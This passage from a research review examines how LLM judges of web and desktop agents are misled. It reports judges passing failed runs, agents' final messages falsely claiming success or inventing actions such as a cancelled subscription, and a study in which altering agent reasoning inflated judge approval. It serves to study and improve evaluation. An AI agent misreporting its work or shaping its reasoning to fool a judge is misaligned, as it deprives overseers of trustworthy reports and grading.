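Each verdict is either success or failure, so flipping one either corrects a mistake or creates one. The share of verdicts flipped is therefore the share corrected plus the share made wrong, and the loss of accuracy is the share made wrong minus the share corrected. The last two columns follow from these two equations.

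| Change to the input | Accuracy | Verdicts flipped | Became wrong (calculated) | Became right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer or different screenshots | Moved by less than 0.5 points | 5–7% | About 3% | About 3% |
| No reasoning | Fell by 1.8 points | 11.6% | About 7% | About 5% |
| No reasoning and no actions | Fell by 7.2 points | 22.7% | About 15% | About 8% |

Some of these flips are noise. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge on the same input several times with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of verdicts flipped. Changing the screenshots had no larger effect than that. Hiding the reasoning had a somewhat larger effect, but it corrected almost as many mistakes as it created.

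Sun and colleagues conclude that the judges' verdicts depend mainly on the text and barely on the visual input, and they call this the mechanism behind the judges' leniency. Their experiments support a weaker claim, because they removed all of the text but always left the judge at least one screenshot. In a separate test, they varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen and found no trend, but a single image of the final page may contain most of what the judge can learn from the screenshots. When Lù and colleagues removed the page entirely, their judge's accuracy fell by about two points. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' conclusion, although it comes from one older model.

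Removing the actions again caused the larger loss. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points without the reasoning and by another 5.4 points without the actions as well. Some runs in this benchmark lasted 100 steps, and a judge given five screenshots had only the action list as a record of the early steps. The judge can therefore get evidence from the list that is missing from the agent's claims.

The agent's reasoning can also help a judge catch failures. Annotators found planning or reasoning errors in 86% of the failed runs, and an agent's text often reveals such errors, for example when it misstates the task. On the hard subset, judges caught planning and reasoning errors more often than perception errors, in which the agent misreads the screen. If the agent has misread a price, its reasoning will repeat the wrong price, and the judge has to look at the image to notice.

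Text did not make up for missing screenshots on long runs. Sun and colleagues tested eight judges on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. On runs of more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. They attribute this to the last five screenshots not being enough to confirm that the agent finished a long task. The judges still had a description of every step, so they may have relied on the agent's account instead. Long tasks may also be harder to judge.

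Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered the judges' accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and by several times that on the web. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the agent's typed text, which shows its intent when the last few screenshots may not. Another possible explanation is that the judges could no longer see the agent's answer. The web agents end a run with an action that contains the answer for the user, and the judges' prompt says that a run whose task asks a question succeeds only if the agent explicitly gives the answer. If the experiment removed that action with the others, a judge that followed the prompt had to fail every correct answer, and accuracy would fall sharply for a reason that has little to do with deference.

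*Gaming the Judge* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the agent's reasoning can change a verdict. Changing only the reasoning, while keeping the actions and screenshots the same, raised judges' false positive rates. Making judges more resistant to such changes often lowered their recall.

Sun and colleagues recommend keeping the full text when a judge labels training data, but the baseline judge in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* is not given the agent's reasoning by default. It is given the actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly across the run. The screenshots show many of the earlier steps, so the judge has less need for the agent's description of them.

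### Hiding all of the agent's text

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for training graphical-interface agents without human labels. One model invents tasks, the agent attempts them, and a judge decides which attempts earn a reward. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the task and every screenshot but none of the agent's responses, because these may contain "hallucinations of success". It must describe each screenshot before giving a verdict, and it can pass an attempt only if the last screenshot shows the task complete.

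To test this design, Yang and colleagues labelled a random set of runs by hand and compared four versions of the judge. They report precision and recall but not the number of runs. The last two columns show the smallest whole-number counts that fit all eight percentages, which imply 47 successful runs. Multiples of these counts would also fit, with the same proportions.

| Input and method | Precision | Recall | Successes passed (calculated) | Failures passed (calculated) |
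|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 47.5% | 40.4% | 19 | 21 |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 29 | 25 |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 35 | 44 |
| All screenshots, several votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 24 | 15 |

When the judge could read the agent's responses, it passed 6 more successful runs and 19 more failed ones. Hiding the responses therefore produced 13 more correct verdicts, and this gain does not depend on how many failed runs the test contained. An agent trained on the judge's rewards also scored slightly higher when the judge could not read the responses.

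The voting version queries the judge several times. In the main system, a run earns a reward only if all four verdicts are positive. Compared with one query on the same screenshots, voting removed 10 false positives and lost 5 true positives. Part of the increase in precision from 44.3% to 61.5% therefore comes from voting, not from hiding the agent's responses.

The result seems to contradict that of Sun and colleagues, whose judges lost accuracy without the reasoning, but the judge in *ZeroGUI* saw every screenshot and could follow the run without the agent's description. It also made many false positives when it read the agent's responses, so hiding them could remove more errors. The tasks may have mattered too. A model generated them for Ubuntu desktop applications and was instructed to propose tasks that someone could evaluate objectively by watching the agent's actions, so the judge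 rarely needs a written answer.

The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 47 successes, or perhaps a small multiple of that number. Yang and colleagues also treat the agent's responses as one input, so their comparison does not separate the effect of the reasoning at each step from that of a closing claim. It shows only that the agent's text as a whole made this judge more lenient.

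### How many false positives must disappear

In *ZeroGUI*, hiding the text cost about 13 points of recall. Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends partly on how often the agent succeeds. With *s* as the share of runs that truly succeed, *R* as recall and *F* as the false positive rate,

accuracy = s·R + (1 − s)·(1 − F).

A loss of recall affects only the successful runs, and a lower false positive rate helps only with the failed ones. If recall falls by 13 points, accuracy improves only when the false positive rate falls by more than

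13·s / (1 − s) points.

| True success rate | False positive rate must fall by more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 points |
| 27%, as in AgentRewardBench | 4.7 points |
| 30% | 5.6 points |
| 43%, as in OSReward | 9.9 points |
| 60% | 19.5 points |
| 80% | 52 points |

A weak agent has few successes for the judge to reject by mistake, so hiding the agent's text can make the judge more accurate even if it prevents only a few false positives. As the agent improves, the same drop in recall causes the judge to reject more successful runs, and there are fewer failures it could wrongly accept.

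A judge that already passes few failed runs has little to gain from hiding the agent's words, because its false positive rate cannot fall below zero. If hiding them lowered every judge's recall by 13 points on OSReward, where 43% of runs succeeded, Claude Opus 4.8 would need to lose almost all of its false positives to stay as accurate, since it passed only 11.1% of failed runs. GPT-4o passed 31% and would need to lose about a third of its false positives. If the success rate were 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 started with the same false positive rate, even eliminating every false positive would not make up for the lost recall. The 13-point loss was measured on a different judge, so it is an assumption for both models, but the comparison shows why hiding the agent's words might help a lenient judge and make a more balanced one less accurate.

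The formula also limits what the 1.8-point loss in OSReward can show. Sun and colleagues do not report how the false positive rate changed when they hid the reasoning, and the same loss of accuracy fits very different outcomes:

- If recall stayed the same, the false positive rate rose by about 3.2 points.
- If recall fell by 4.2 points, the false positive rate did not change.
- If recall fell by 13 points, the false positive rate fell by about 6.7 points.

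In the last case, hiding the reasoning would have made judges pass noticeably fewer failed attempts, even though their accuracy fell. The published averages cannot distinguish between these cases, so they do not establish whether the reasoning causes leniency.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, but a developer who keeps only the passed runs as training examples cares more about precision. Precision improves whenever false positives fall by a larger proportion than true positives, regardless of how often the agent succeeds. In *ZeroGUI*, hiding the responses removed 17% of the true positives and 43% of the false positives. If Claude Opus 4.8 lost 13 points of recall on OSReward, it would lose about 14% of its true positives. Its precision would then rise if its false positive rate fell from 11.1% to below about 9.5%, but its accuracy would improve only if the rate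 fell to about 1.2%. Hiding the agent's text could therefore make the same judge better for selecting training runs but worse for measuring how often an agent succeeds.

### When the message is the answer

Hiding the agent's text helps only if the judge can still grade the task without it. The judge can't do so when the user asked a question, because the answer is in the closing message. Such tasks are common on the web. When Sun and colleagues collected web tasks for their wider dataset, the most frequent types were mainly requests for facts such as prices, dates, contact details and opening hours. A similar problem arises in the desktop benchmark OSWorld, where 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible by design and the agent succeeds by recognising this and reporting it. A judge that sees only screenshots cannot tell whether the agent did so.

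Hiding the closing message from every task would therefore hurt the judge's accuracy. Suppose that a third of an agent's successful runs answer a question and that the judge follows the rule in OSReward's prompt, which requires an explicit answer. Without the message, the judge must fail all of those runs. The average judge in OSReward accepted 93% of successes, so its recall would drop by about 31 points. At that benchmark's success rate, the false positive rate would have to fall by almost 24 points to keep accuracy the same. The average judge passed only 23% of failures to begin with, so it would be slightly less accurate than before even if it stopped passing failures altogether.

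A designer could instead hide the agent's stated reasoning from the judge on every task and show the closing message only when the user asked for information. The judge would still see the answer when there is one, and claims such as "the order is placed" would be hidden on tasks where it doesn't need them. For mixed tasks, such as booking a room and reporting its price, the designer would have to extract the answer from the message or let the judge also see the claim that the room was booked.

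Once the judge can see an answer, it has to check it. Mohammadi's experiment tested this directly with 50 runs in which the agent handled the case correctly but made one promise in its reply that nothing in the record supported. Everything else matched the correct run. The judge that saw every step and had instructions to check them caught only 9 of the 50. It caught all 8 runs in which the invented sentence was an apology that offered a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 runs that used one of the other three invented sentences.

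One reply ended by telling the customer the agent had also cancelled a subscription linked to the order. No step in the record mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported no faults, with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 39 of the 41 runs where the judge missed a made-up claim, its explanation discussed the reply, and in 11 of those it mentioned the false sentence and accepted it.

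Seeing the agent's steps barely helped. After subtracting the share of matching correct runs that each judge flagged, the judge that saw every step detected 18% of the invented promises, and the judge that saw only the request and reply detected 16%. In a separate comparison, Mohammadi kept the instruction to check each step and changed only whether the judge could see the steps. This made no measurable difference on the two types of fault that alter the reply. A judge may thus have evidence that a statement is false and still not check the statement against it.

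These figures come from four sentences and one fairly small model. The agent had also done the main task correctly, so the judge may have treated the added promise as minor. A larger model that checks a price against a screenshot might do much better.

For web agents, none of these experiments isolates the effect of the final response. Lù and colleagues kept the agent's text in every version of their input. When Sun and colleagues hid the reasoning, the judge could still read the actions, including the one containing the agent's answer. When they also removed the actions, the judge lost far more than the final response. Yang and colleagues hid all the responses together. Mohammadi's experiment with invented promises comes closest because only the reply changed, but it used customer-support runs in which the agent had already handled the case correctly.

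A proper test would use failed web runs that end with a claim of success and change only the closing message. Deleting the message could bias the result, because a judge might treat its absence as a sign that the agent never finished. For tasks that require an action, replacing the message with a neutral statement that the run has ended would avoid this. For tasks that ask a question, the researcher would have to keep the answer and vary only the claims around it. The researcher would then report the false positive rate separately for the two kinds of task.

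## Why does a judge take the agent's word, and which instructions change that?

A judge may pass a failed run for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

The judge may accept the agent's claim because it wasn't given the page needed to check it. With only the last screenshot, for example, it cannot verify that the agent sorted a list three pages earlier. If missing pages were the main cause, showing the judge the whole run should remove most false positives.

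The judge may also favour whatever its context contains. A language model bases its verdict on the text and images it is given, and a record of purposeful steps towards a goal may make approval its most likely output. Such a judge would pass failed runs even if it saw every page and none of the agent's explanations. It could still correctly describe what the task requires if asked before seeing the run.

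A judge may misread the screen. If so, its errors should involve counts, small labels and icons. Instructions about how to reason should make little difference.

### Agreement bias

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave their judges a screenshot for every step of a run and the action that followed it, but left out the agent's stated reasoning. The judges could still read the agent's closing answer, because it was part of the run's final action. They rated each run a success, partial success or failure, and only "success" counted as a pass.

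An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena and succeeded on 47%. UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, attempted the 369 desktop tasks of OSWorld and succeeded on 22%. The benchmarks' own scripts labeled each run as a success or failure. Because such scripts make mistakes, Andrade and colleagues first repaired those of VisualWebArena and checked them against human labels from AgentRewardBench. The repaired scripts passed 92% of the runs that the human annotators had passed and none of the runs they had failed.

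Andrade and colleagues tested 14 judges, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. The judges passed 29% to 74% of failed runs on VisualWebArena and 14% to 58% on OSWorld. GPT-5 had the lowest rate on both benchmarks and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the highest. The researchers call a judge's tendency to approve whatever behaviour it is shown *agreement bias*.

The judges had every page, so missing pages cannot explain these errors. The errors were also more common on short runs than on long ones. Three judges passed an average of 60% of failed VisualWebArena runs that lasted one to five steps, but only 35% of those that lasted more than 20. On OSWorld, the rate fell from 59% for runs of up to ten steps to 11% for runs of more than 30. Only 2% of those long desktop runs succeeded, and in many of them the agent had visibly strayed from the task, such as by opening irrelevant applications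 or deleting files.

Sun and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling on long runs. But their judges saw only the last five screenshots, so some errors on long runs may come from pages the judge never saw. That does not explain why a judge passes a failed five-step run after seeing all five steps.

The false positive rate seems to depend more on the agent's strength than on judges preferring the work of their own model or its relatives. As the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 37% of the failures of an agent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37% of those of an agent on GPT-4o, which succeeded about equally often. It passed 53% of the failures of a stronger agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Self-preference could account for some of that, but GPT-4.1 passed 48% of the same agent's failures and Qwen3-32B passed 51%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker model than the agent's, passed 72%.

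Andrade and colleagues also tried 28 ways of asking for the verdict. They used numerical scores, lists of options and true-or-false statements, reversed or shuffled the order of the criteria, and reworded the labels. The judge's answers still clustered at the favourable end, and it rarely chose "uncertain" when that was an option. When asked to rate from 1 to 10 how confident it was that a run was correct, it placed 74% of the runs in the top tenth of the scale, although fewer than half had succeeded.

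### How much of this is deference

Most of these judges' errors cannot come from believing the agent's step-by-step explanations, because the judges never read them. Agreement bias is therefore broader than deference to the agent, and hiding those explanations will not remove it. However, the judges could still see the agent's closing message, and two published cases show how a judge may use it.

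In one run, the user wanted the least expensive red blanket. The agent searched for "red blanket", opened the first result, put it in the cart and reported that it had added the least expensive one. The judge, which used the AER prompt of Pan and colleagues, wrote that the agent had never compared prices and that its message was misleading. But it gave this too little weight and passed the run on the grounds that a red blanket was in the cart.

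In the other case, the task was to find the listing whose picture contained a Black Friday logo and report the item's location. The agent named a neighbourhood in Washington, D.C. as its first action, without opening any listing. The judge passed the run and wrote that the location came from the product page, but no such page appears in the record. The answer happened to match the benchmark's, so the script passed the run too, and the judge's verdict counted as correct. A false positive rate based on such scripts therefore misses cases where the judge accepts an unsupported answer that turns out to be right.

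### Describing success before seeing the run

Andrade and colleagues noticed that the same models could describe how to do a task properly when asked about it separately. They used this to build *Self-Grounded Verification* (SGV), a method that sends the model two requests.

In the first request, the model receives the goal *g* and the starting page *o*₁ and writes a description *k* of how people typically accomplish such a task. It sees nothing that the agent did. In the second, it receives the goal, the whole trajectory τ and the description, and returns a verdict *v*. The difference from an ordinary judge lies in what the model can see when it writes each part:

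- Ordinary judge: (*g*, τ) → *v*
- SGV: (*g*, *o*₁) → *k*, then (*g*, τ, *k*) → *v*

One task was to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on its packaging from the "Deodorants & Antiperspirants" category. The agent searched for "deodorant killer", added the first result to the cart and stopped. The ordinary judge passed the run and wrote that the agent had added the cheapest matching product and completed every necessary step.

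Under SGV, the model first wrote a seven-step procedure: go to the category, search for the product, filter the results and sort them by price, look through the listings for the word on the packaging, open the product page if the packaging is unclear, add the item to the cart, and check out. Given this procedure and the run, the model returned "partial success", which counts as a fail. The reasons in its output were that the agent had neither confirmed the word on the packaging nor sorted by price.

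The verdict was right, but the judge's explanation did not mention that the agent never checked out, although checkout was the last item in the judge's own description. SGV gives the judge a standard but, unlike a rubric, does not force the judge to go through it line by line.

The table gives the results on VisualWebArena. The false positive rates are 100% minus the published share of failures caught.

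| Judge | Failed runs passed, ordinary | Failed runs passed, SGV | Successful runs passed, ordinary | Successful runs passed, SGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 58% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 58% | 91% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 29% | 90% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 45% | 30% | 90% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69% | 38% | 94% | 84% |
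| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 29% | 88% | 86% |
| o1 | 38% | 27% | 80% | 83% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 27% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano | 42% | 34% | 78% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 19% | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 32% | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53% | 32% | 86% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B, extended reasoning | 50% | 31% | 85% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 44% | 85% | 80% |

With SGV, every judge approved fewer failed runs, and all but o1 also approved fewer successful ones. GPT-4.1 mini improved most at rejecting failed runs, but its recall fell by ten points. SGV also worked on other agents' runs, raising precision on the VisualWebArena part of AgentRewardBench from 73% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 80% to 86% for o4-mini.

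All of these models are at least a generation old. Newer judges seem to start from a lower error rate. GPT-5.5 passed 12% of failures in Sun and colleagues' test, though that test used different runs and different input. GPT-5 gained less from SGV than GPT-4.1 did, so a current model may gain even less.

### Why the description has to come first

SGV makes the judge write more text, use general knowledge about the web and work in two stages. Andrade and colleagues separated the effects of some of these changes in further tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena, and they tested several simpler changes on the same runs.

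| Version of the judge | Failed runs passed | Successful runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: reasons step by step, then gives a verdict | 53% | 90% |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 56% | 91% |
| Success or failure only, no "partial success" | 64% | 90% |
| AER prompt of Pan and colleagues | 47% | 83% |
| Majority of eight verdicts | 52% | 92% |
| Extended reasoning | 45% | 90% |
| Web search available to the judge | 56% | 92% |
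| Description and verdict in one reply | 51% | 90% |
| Description in a separate request, same instructions | 33% | 85% |
| SGV, with a prompt written for the first request | 29% | 84% |

The model was asked to describe how to do the task and then judge the run. When it wrote the description and verdict in one reply, with the run already in view, the false positive rate hardly changed. When it wrote the description in a separate request, before seeing the run, the rate fell to 33%. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model that can see the run tends to write a description that fits what the agent did. For the deodorant, it might describe the task as searching for the product and adding it to the cart.

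This is good evidence that the judge favours what is in its context, but it isn't quite conclusive because the two versions also differ in where the description appears. In SGV, the second request presents the description as general knowledge supplied to the judge, whereas in the single reply it is part of the judge's own answer. A model might give a standard more weight when it receives it as input.

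A lack of general knowledge does not seem to be why the judge takes the agent's word. Web search did not help the ordinary judge, and a description written by the weaker Flash-Lite model worked almost as well as the judge's own, with a false positive rate of 31%. Combining descriptions from three model families lowered that rate to 24%, with a recall of 82%.

Misreading the screen explains only part of the ordinary judge's errors. SGV gives the model the same screenshots, so better vision can't explain why it catches failures that the model previously passed. The failures that SGV still misses are more likely to be visual. In one, the agent and the judge both miscounted the objects in a picture. In another, the judge detected that the agent had not submitted a comment, but missed that the agent had miscounted red keys and written the comment in the wrong place. Andrade and colleagues think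 such cases account for most of the remaining false positives, but they base this on reading examples and give no count.

Andrade and colleagues also suggest two possible reasons for this bias, both from earlier research on language models. Training on human ratings may teach a model to please the reader even when that makes it less accurate, and pretraining may store knowledge in a form that the model retrieves only when a question is asked in a certain way. They trained no judges, so their experiments don't test either idea.

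### Cheaper instructions

**Describing the expected screens in the same prompt.** *ZeroGUI* (Yang and colleagues) instructs its judge to first describe what the screenshots should look like if the agent completed the task. This resembles SGV, but the model does everything in one reply with the screenshots already in view. That arrangement barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. *ZeroGUI* did not test the judge without this instruction, so its effect is unknown.

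Their prompt also contains a worked example, which may matter as much. In it, an agent has to save some emails to a Google Drive folder, and the last of eight screenshots still shows an open window for choosing where to save them. The sample answer scores the run 0 because no screenshot shows the agent saving anything. A judge following this example would fail a run when evidence is missing, whereas under the WebVoyager conflict rule it would believe the agent's claims about what the screenshot does not show. Yang and colleagues did not test the example separately either.

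A judge might find it harder to approve a run if it first has to list what went wrong. The nearest published design is in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro generated 3,000 tasks, attempted them and judged its own attempts, and a smaller agent was then trained on those that passed. The judge answers four fixed questions about each run and labels it a success or a failure, with the answer options in random order.

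Lù and Reddy did not measure whether the questions or their order change the verdict, and they say they never compared the judge with human labels. The judge passed 77% of the attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro solves 51% of WebArena's own tasks on the same websites. The generated tasks may be easier, the judge may be lenient, and WebArena's tests reject some good runs. Lù and Reddy's data can't show how much each of these contributes to the gap.

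They did test another part of the judge's input, a hint about the expected outcome. The model that invents a task explores the website and writes the hint before any attempt, for example that a repository should contain a new file with a certain name. Only the judge sees it. Like the description in SGV, the hint sets a standard that the agent's run cannot influence, and it can name real items because the model has visited the site. After 600 training runs in each condition, the agent scored 37.8% on WebArena when the judge had hints and 35.4% when it did not, a difference of about nine tasks out of 381. This comparison measures the effect of the hints only indirectly, through the score of an agent trained on the judge's choices.

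In every prompt for their main tests, Andrade and colleagues told the judge not to assume that the agent's work was correct or incorrect, and to give the most weight to the screenshots. The ordinary judges still passed up to 74% of failed runs. The AER prompt omitted both instructions, but it also differed in its other instructions and in what the judge saw, so the effect of these two alone is unknown. Sun and colleagues warned their judges that the history might contain false claims but didn't test the warning separately. In *Gaming the Judge*, warnings only partly reduced the effect of altered reasoning and somewhat lowered recall.

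When researchers tested voting on its own, the effect depended on the voting rule. Andrade and colleagues found that taking the majority of eight verdicts changed almost nothing. On failed VisualWebArena runs, a single verdict sampled from the judge was right only 48% of the time, and a majority vote cannot correct a judge that tends to misjudge the same runs.

Requiring unanimity does more, because a single doubtful verdict fails the run. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it raised precision but lowered recall somewhat. If the four votes had been independent, and each had passed a successful run 61.7% of the time, as a single query did, all four would have passed only 14% of successful runs. They actually passed 51.1%, so the judge mostly repeated its own verdicts, right or wrong. Adding more votes would therefore help less and less.

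Andrade and colleagues also tested the effect of longer reasoning on its own. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's false positive rate by only three points, and in the published examples the judge often used it to justify a wrong verdict. Turning on the model's extended reasoning, which it performs before it answers, lowered the rate from 53% to 45% on VisualWebArena with no loss of recall. On OSWorld, the rate fell from 37% to 27% and recall fell by two points. For Qwen3-235B, the gain on VisualWebArena was only three points. SGV alone did better than extended reasoning alone on both benchmarks.

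The simplest change in the table is to offer "partial success" as a third verdict and count it as a fail. Compared with a plain choice between success and failure, this lowered the false positive rate on VisualWebArena from 64% to 53% without changing recall. On OSWorld, it lowered the rate by only two points, and recall also fell by two points. The judge seems to move some of its doubtful approvals to the third verdict.

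SGV needs one more request than an ordinary judge. The first request doesn't depend on the run, so a developer judging many attempts at one task from the same starting page could reuse the description. Yang and colleagues, for example, sampled 64 attempts at each training task.

### Does the judge become better or only stricter?

A judge can pass fewer failed runs just by becoming less likely to pass any run. Recall fell for 13 of the 14 judges under SGV on VisualWebArena, so the method might have made them stricter without making them better at telling success from failure.

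Checking this requires both recall and the false positive rate. If an instruction made a judge reject a random share of the runs it would otherwise pass, both rates would fall by the same proportion and precision would not change. With SGV, the recall of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 90% to 84%, so the judge rejected about one in 15 of the successes it used to pass. Rejecting runs at random at that rate would have lowered its false positive rate from 53% to about 49%. The rate instead fell to 29%, and precision rose from about 60% to 72% on these runs.

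The AER prompt, by contrast, seems mostly to have made the judge stricter. It reduced recall by 8% and the false positive rate by 11%, in relative terms, and precision hardly changed. That judge saw only the last screenshot, so the result may be due as much to its input as to its instructions.

However, random rejection is an easy standard to beat. A judge that became more cautious would reject the runs it was least sure about, and more of those would be failures than in a random selection. An experiment by Andrade and colleagues allows a harder comparison. They took eight verdicts from the ordinary judge on each run and used the share of "success" votes to measure its confidence. They used 605 labelled runs to set the share needed for a pass, then tested that threshold on the remaining 305.

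| Judge, on the 305 test runs | Failed runs passed | Successful runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one verdict | 59% | 92% |
| Ordinary, eight votes with a fitted threshold | 32% | 77% |
| SGV, one verdict | 29% | 84% |

The fitted threshold, which required hundreds of correct labels, shows how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could judge if its own doubts were treated more strictly. SGV used no labels, yet it passed slightly fewer failures and seven points more of the successes, so strictness alone does not explain its result. With SGV, a few judges also passed both fewer failed runs and more successful ones, including o1 on web tasks and Qwen3-32B on OSWorld, though Qwen3-32B's recall gain amounts to only about three runs.

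Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall fell by 6 points and its false positive rate by 24, so by the accuracy formula used earlier, its verdicts become more accurate overall if the agent succeeds on fewer than 80% of its tasks. For Flash-Lite, whose recall fell by 7 points and false positive rate by 16, the limit is about 70%.

Some of the lost recall may also come from how the runs were labeled. In one run, the agent had to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes from a particular category. It searched, bought the first result and never sorted by price. The script passed the run, but with SGV the judge failed it because nothing showed that the print was the cheapest or came from the right category. This counted as a false negative. Sun and colleagues' rule for annotators requires the agent to verify its answer, and under that rule the judge would arguably have been right.

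In other cases the judge is too strict. One user would have accepted an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, and the agent had completed the task correctly. But the SGV judge required the cheapest item across both states, and the agent ran out of steps trying to comply. In this test, the agent received the judge's objections and could then continue. The judge wrongly rejected 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still finished most of them correctly, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success into failure. When a judge selects training runs or sets a reward, the agent can't continue after a rejection, so every good run that the judge rejects is lost.

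## Does checking each claim against the screenshots work better?

Self-Grounded Verification gave the judge a standard for the run, but the judge could still skip parts of it, as when it overlooked the missing checkout. Several other designs make the judge look for evidence on each item in a list. The list may come from the user's request, the agent's message or both, and its source determines which errors the judge can catch.

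### Splitting a message into claims

Suppose a user asks for a hotel room for 30 March with breakfast and free cancellation. The agent ends with the message "I booked the room for 30 March with breakfast". This message contains three claims, and a judge can look for each of them in the screenshots.

| Claim | What the screenshots show | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The stay is on 30 March | The payment page gives 30 March as the arrival date | Supported |
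| The rate includes breakfast | The same page describes the rate as "room only" | Contradicted |
| The agent made the booking | The agent clicked "Pay", and the run ended while the next page was loading | Not shown |

A judge that checks the sentence as a whole may well pass the run, because the screenshots show the right date and a payment page. If it has to mark each claim separately, it must also check for breakfast, and it should fail the run because the words "room only" mean breakfast isn't included.

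The list doesn't include free cancellation, though, because the agent never mentioned it. A judge that checks only the agent's claims can pass an agent that did part of the task and reported that part truthfully. A list drawn from the request would include free cancellation, but it could miss a false claim about something the user didn't request, like the invented subscription cancellation in Mohammadi's experiment.

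In *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents whose users revise their goals, a model reads the agent's final response and writes one or more claims for each constraint in the request. If every hotel must offer free breakfast, each hotel the agent returned gets its own claim. The evaluator checks some claims against the response alone and the rest against the pages in the record.

### WebJudge's list of requirements

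Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced WebJudge together with Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. WebJudge takes its list from the request and works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task description and lists its key points. If the task asks for the "cheapest" or "latest" item, the key point is that the agent must use the site's sort function.
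2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score at least 3.
3. A model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots with the notes on them, and the action history. It then returns success or failure.

The final prompt is strict about filters. If the user wants a price between $25 and $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0–$200, the judge must fail the run. It must also fail an agent that types every requirement into the search box when the site has filters for them, because the search results may not meet all the requirements.

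In its standard form, WebJudge receives the agent's actions but not its stated reasoning or final response. Some agents don't provide these texts, and Xue and colleagues found that final responses often contained false statements. One agent, asked for cars near Kentwood, Michigan, listed cars in Wisconsin and California as if they met the request. Because WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's claims, it can't check them against the screenshots. It could catch the missing free cancellation in the hotel example, but it wouldn't compare the word "breakfast" in the message with the page.

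Xue and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on runs from six agents. On average, WebJudge agreed with the labels on 83.6% of runs with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini. The WebVoyager judge, which, unlike WebJudge, reads the agent's final response, agreed on 73.9% and 78.7% with the same models. Xue and colleagues attribute its lower agreement mainly to false statements in those responses that led it to pass failed runs. WebJudge-7B, which uses a small trained model to select the screenshots, agreed on 87.0%.

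WebJudge's disagreements can be split into two kinds of error using the published success rates and the same arithmetic as for the WebVoyager figures earlier.

| Version of WebJudge | Failed runs passed (calculated) | Successful runs rejected (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 9% | 23% |
| WebJudge-7B | 8% | 22% |

The results vary widely between agents, which the averages don't show. When judging OpenAI's Operator, the strongest agent in the test, the GPT-4o version marked about 37% of failed runs as successful, and the o4-mini version about 17%.

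The human annotators worked from the task, the action history and the screenshots. If they, like the judge, did not see the agent's final response, both could count a run as a success when it opened the right page but gave the user a wrong answer. These agreement figures may therefore leave out some of the errors that matter most when the task is to answer a question.

In one test, on AgentRewardBench, Xue and colleagues gave WebJudge the agent's reasoning along with each action. With GPT-4o, WebJudge had a precision of 73.7% and a recall of 71.2%, compared with 69.8% and 83.1% for the simplified judge on the same model. Its false positive rate works out at about 9%, compared with 13% for the simplified judge. With o4-mini, WebJudge's precision rose to 82.0% and its false positive rate fell to about 4%, the same as for the handwritten tests, but it rejected more than half of the successful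 runs.

### WebJudge against a voting judge

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed a judge for a system that generates training data for desktop agents. They ran an agent on 500 randomly chosen tasks and scored the runs with WebJudge and with the voting judge from *ZeroGUI*. Expert annotators then checked the verdicts and agreed with WebJudge on 90.0% of runs and with the voting judge on 76.6%.

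The F1 scores were 77.3 and 66.5. If success is the positive class, as is usual, these scores and agreement rates mean that WebJudge correctly passed 85 runs and the voting judge 116. At least 116 of the 500 runs must then have succeeded. WebJudge made only 50 errors in total, so no more than 135 can have succeeded. These limits give a range for each error rate:

| Judge | Failed runs passed (calculated) | Successful runs rejected (calculated) |
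|---|---|---|
| *ZeroGUI*'s voting judge | 27–30% | 0–14% |
| WebJudge | 0–5% | 27–37% |

WebJudge was much stricter and better at telling successful runs from failed ones. At least 82% of the runs it passed had succeeded, compared with about 50–54% for the voting judge. Neither judge receives the agent's explanations, so deference to them can't account for the gap. Bu and colleagues credit WebJudge's three steps but did not test them separately. Their annotators also started from the judges' verdicts, which may have raised agreement with both judges.

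### How the Universal Verifier uses the agent's account

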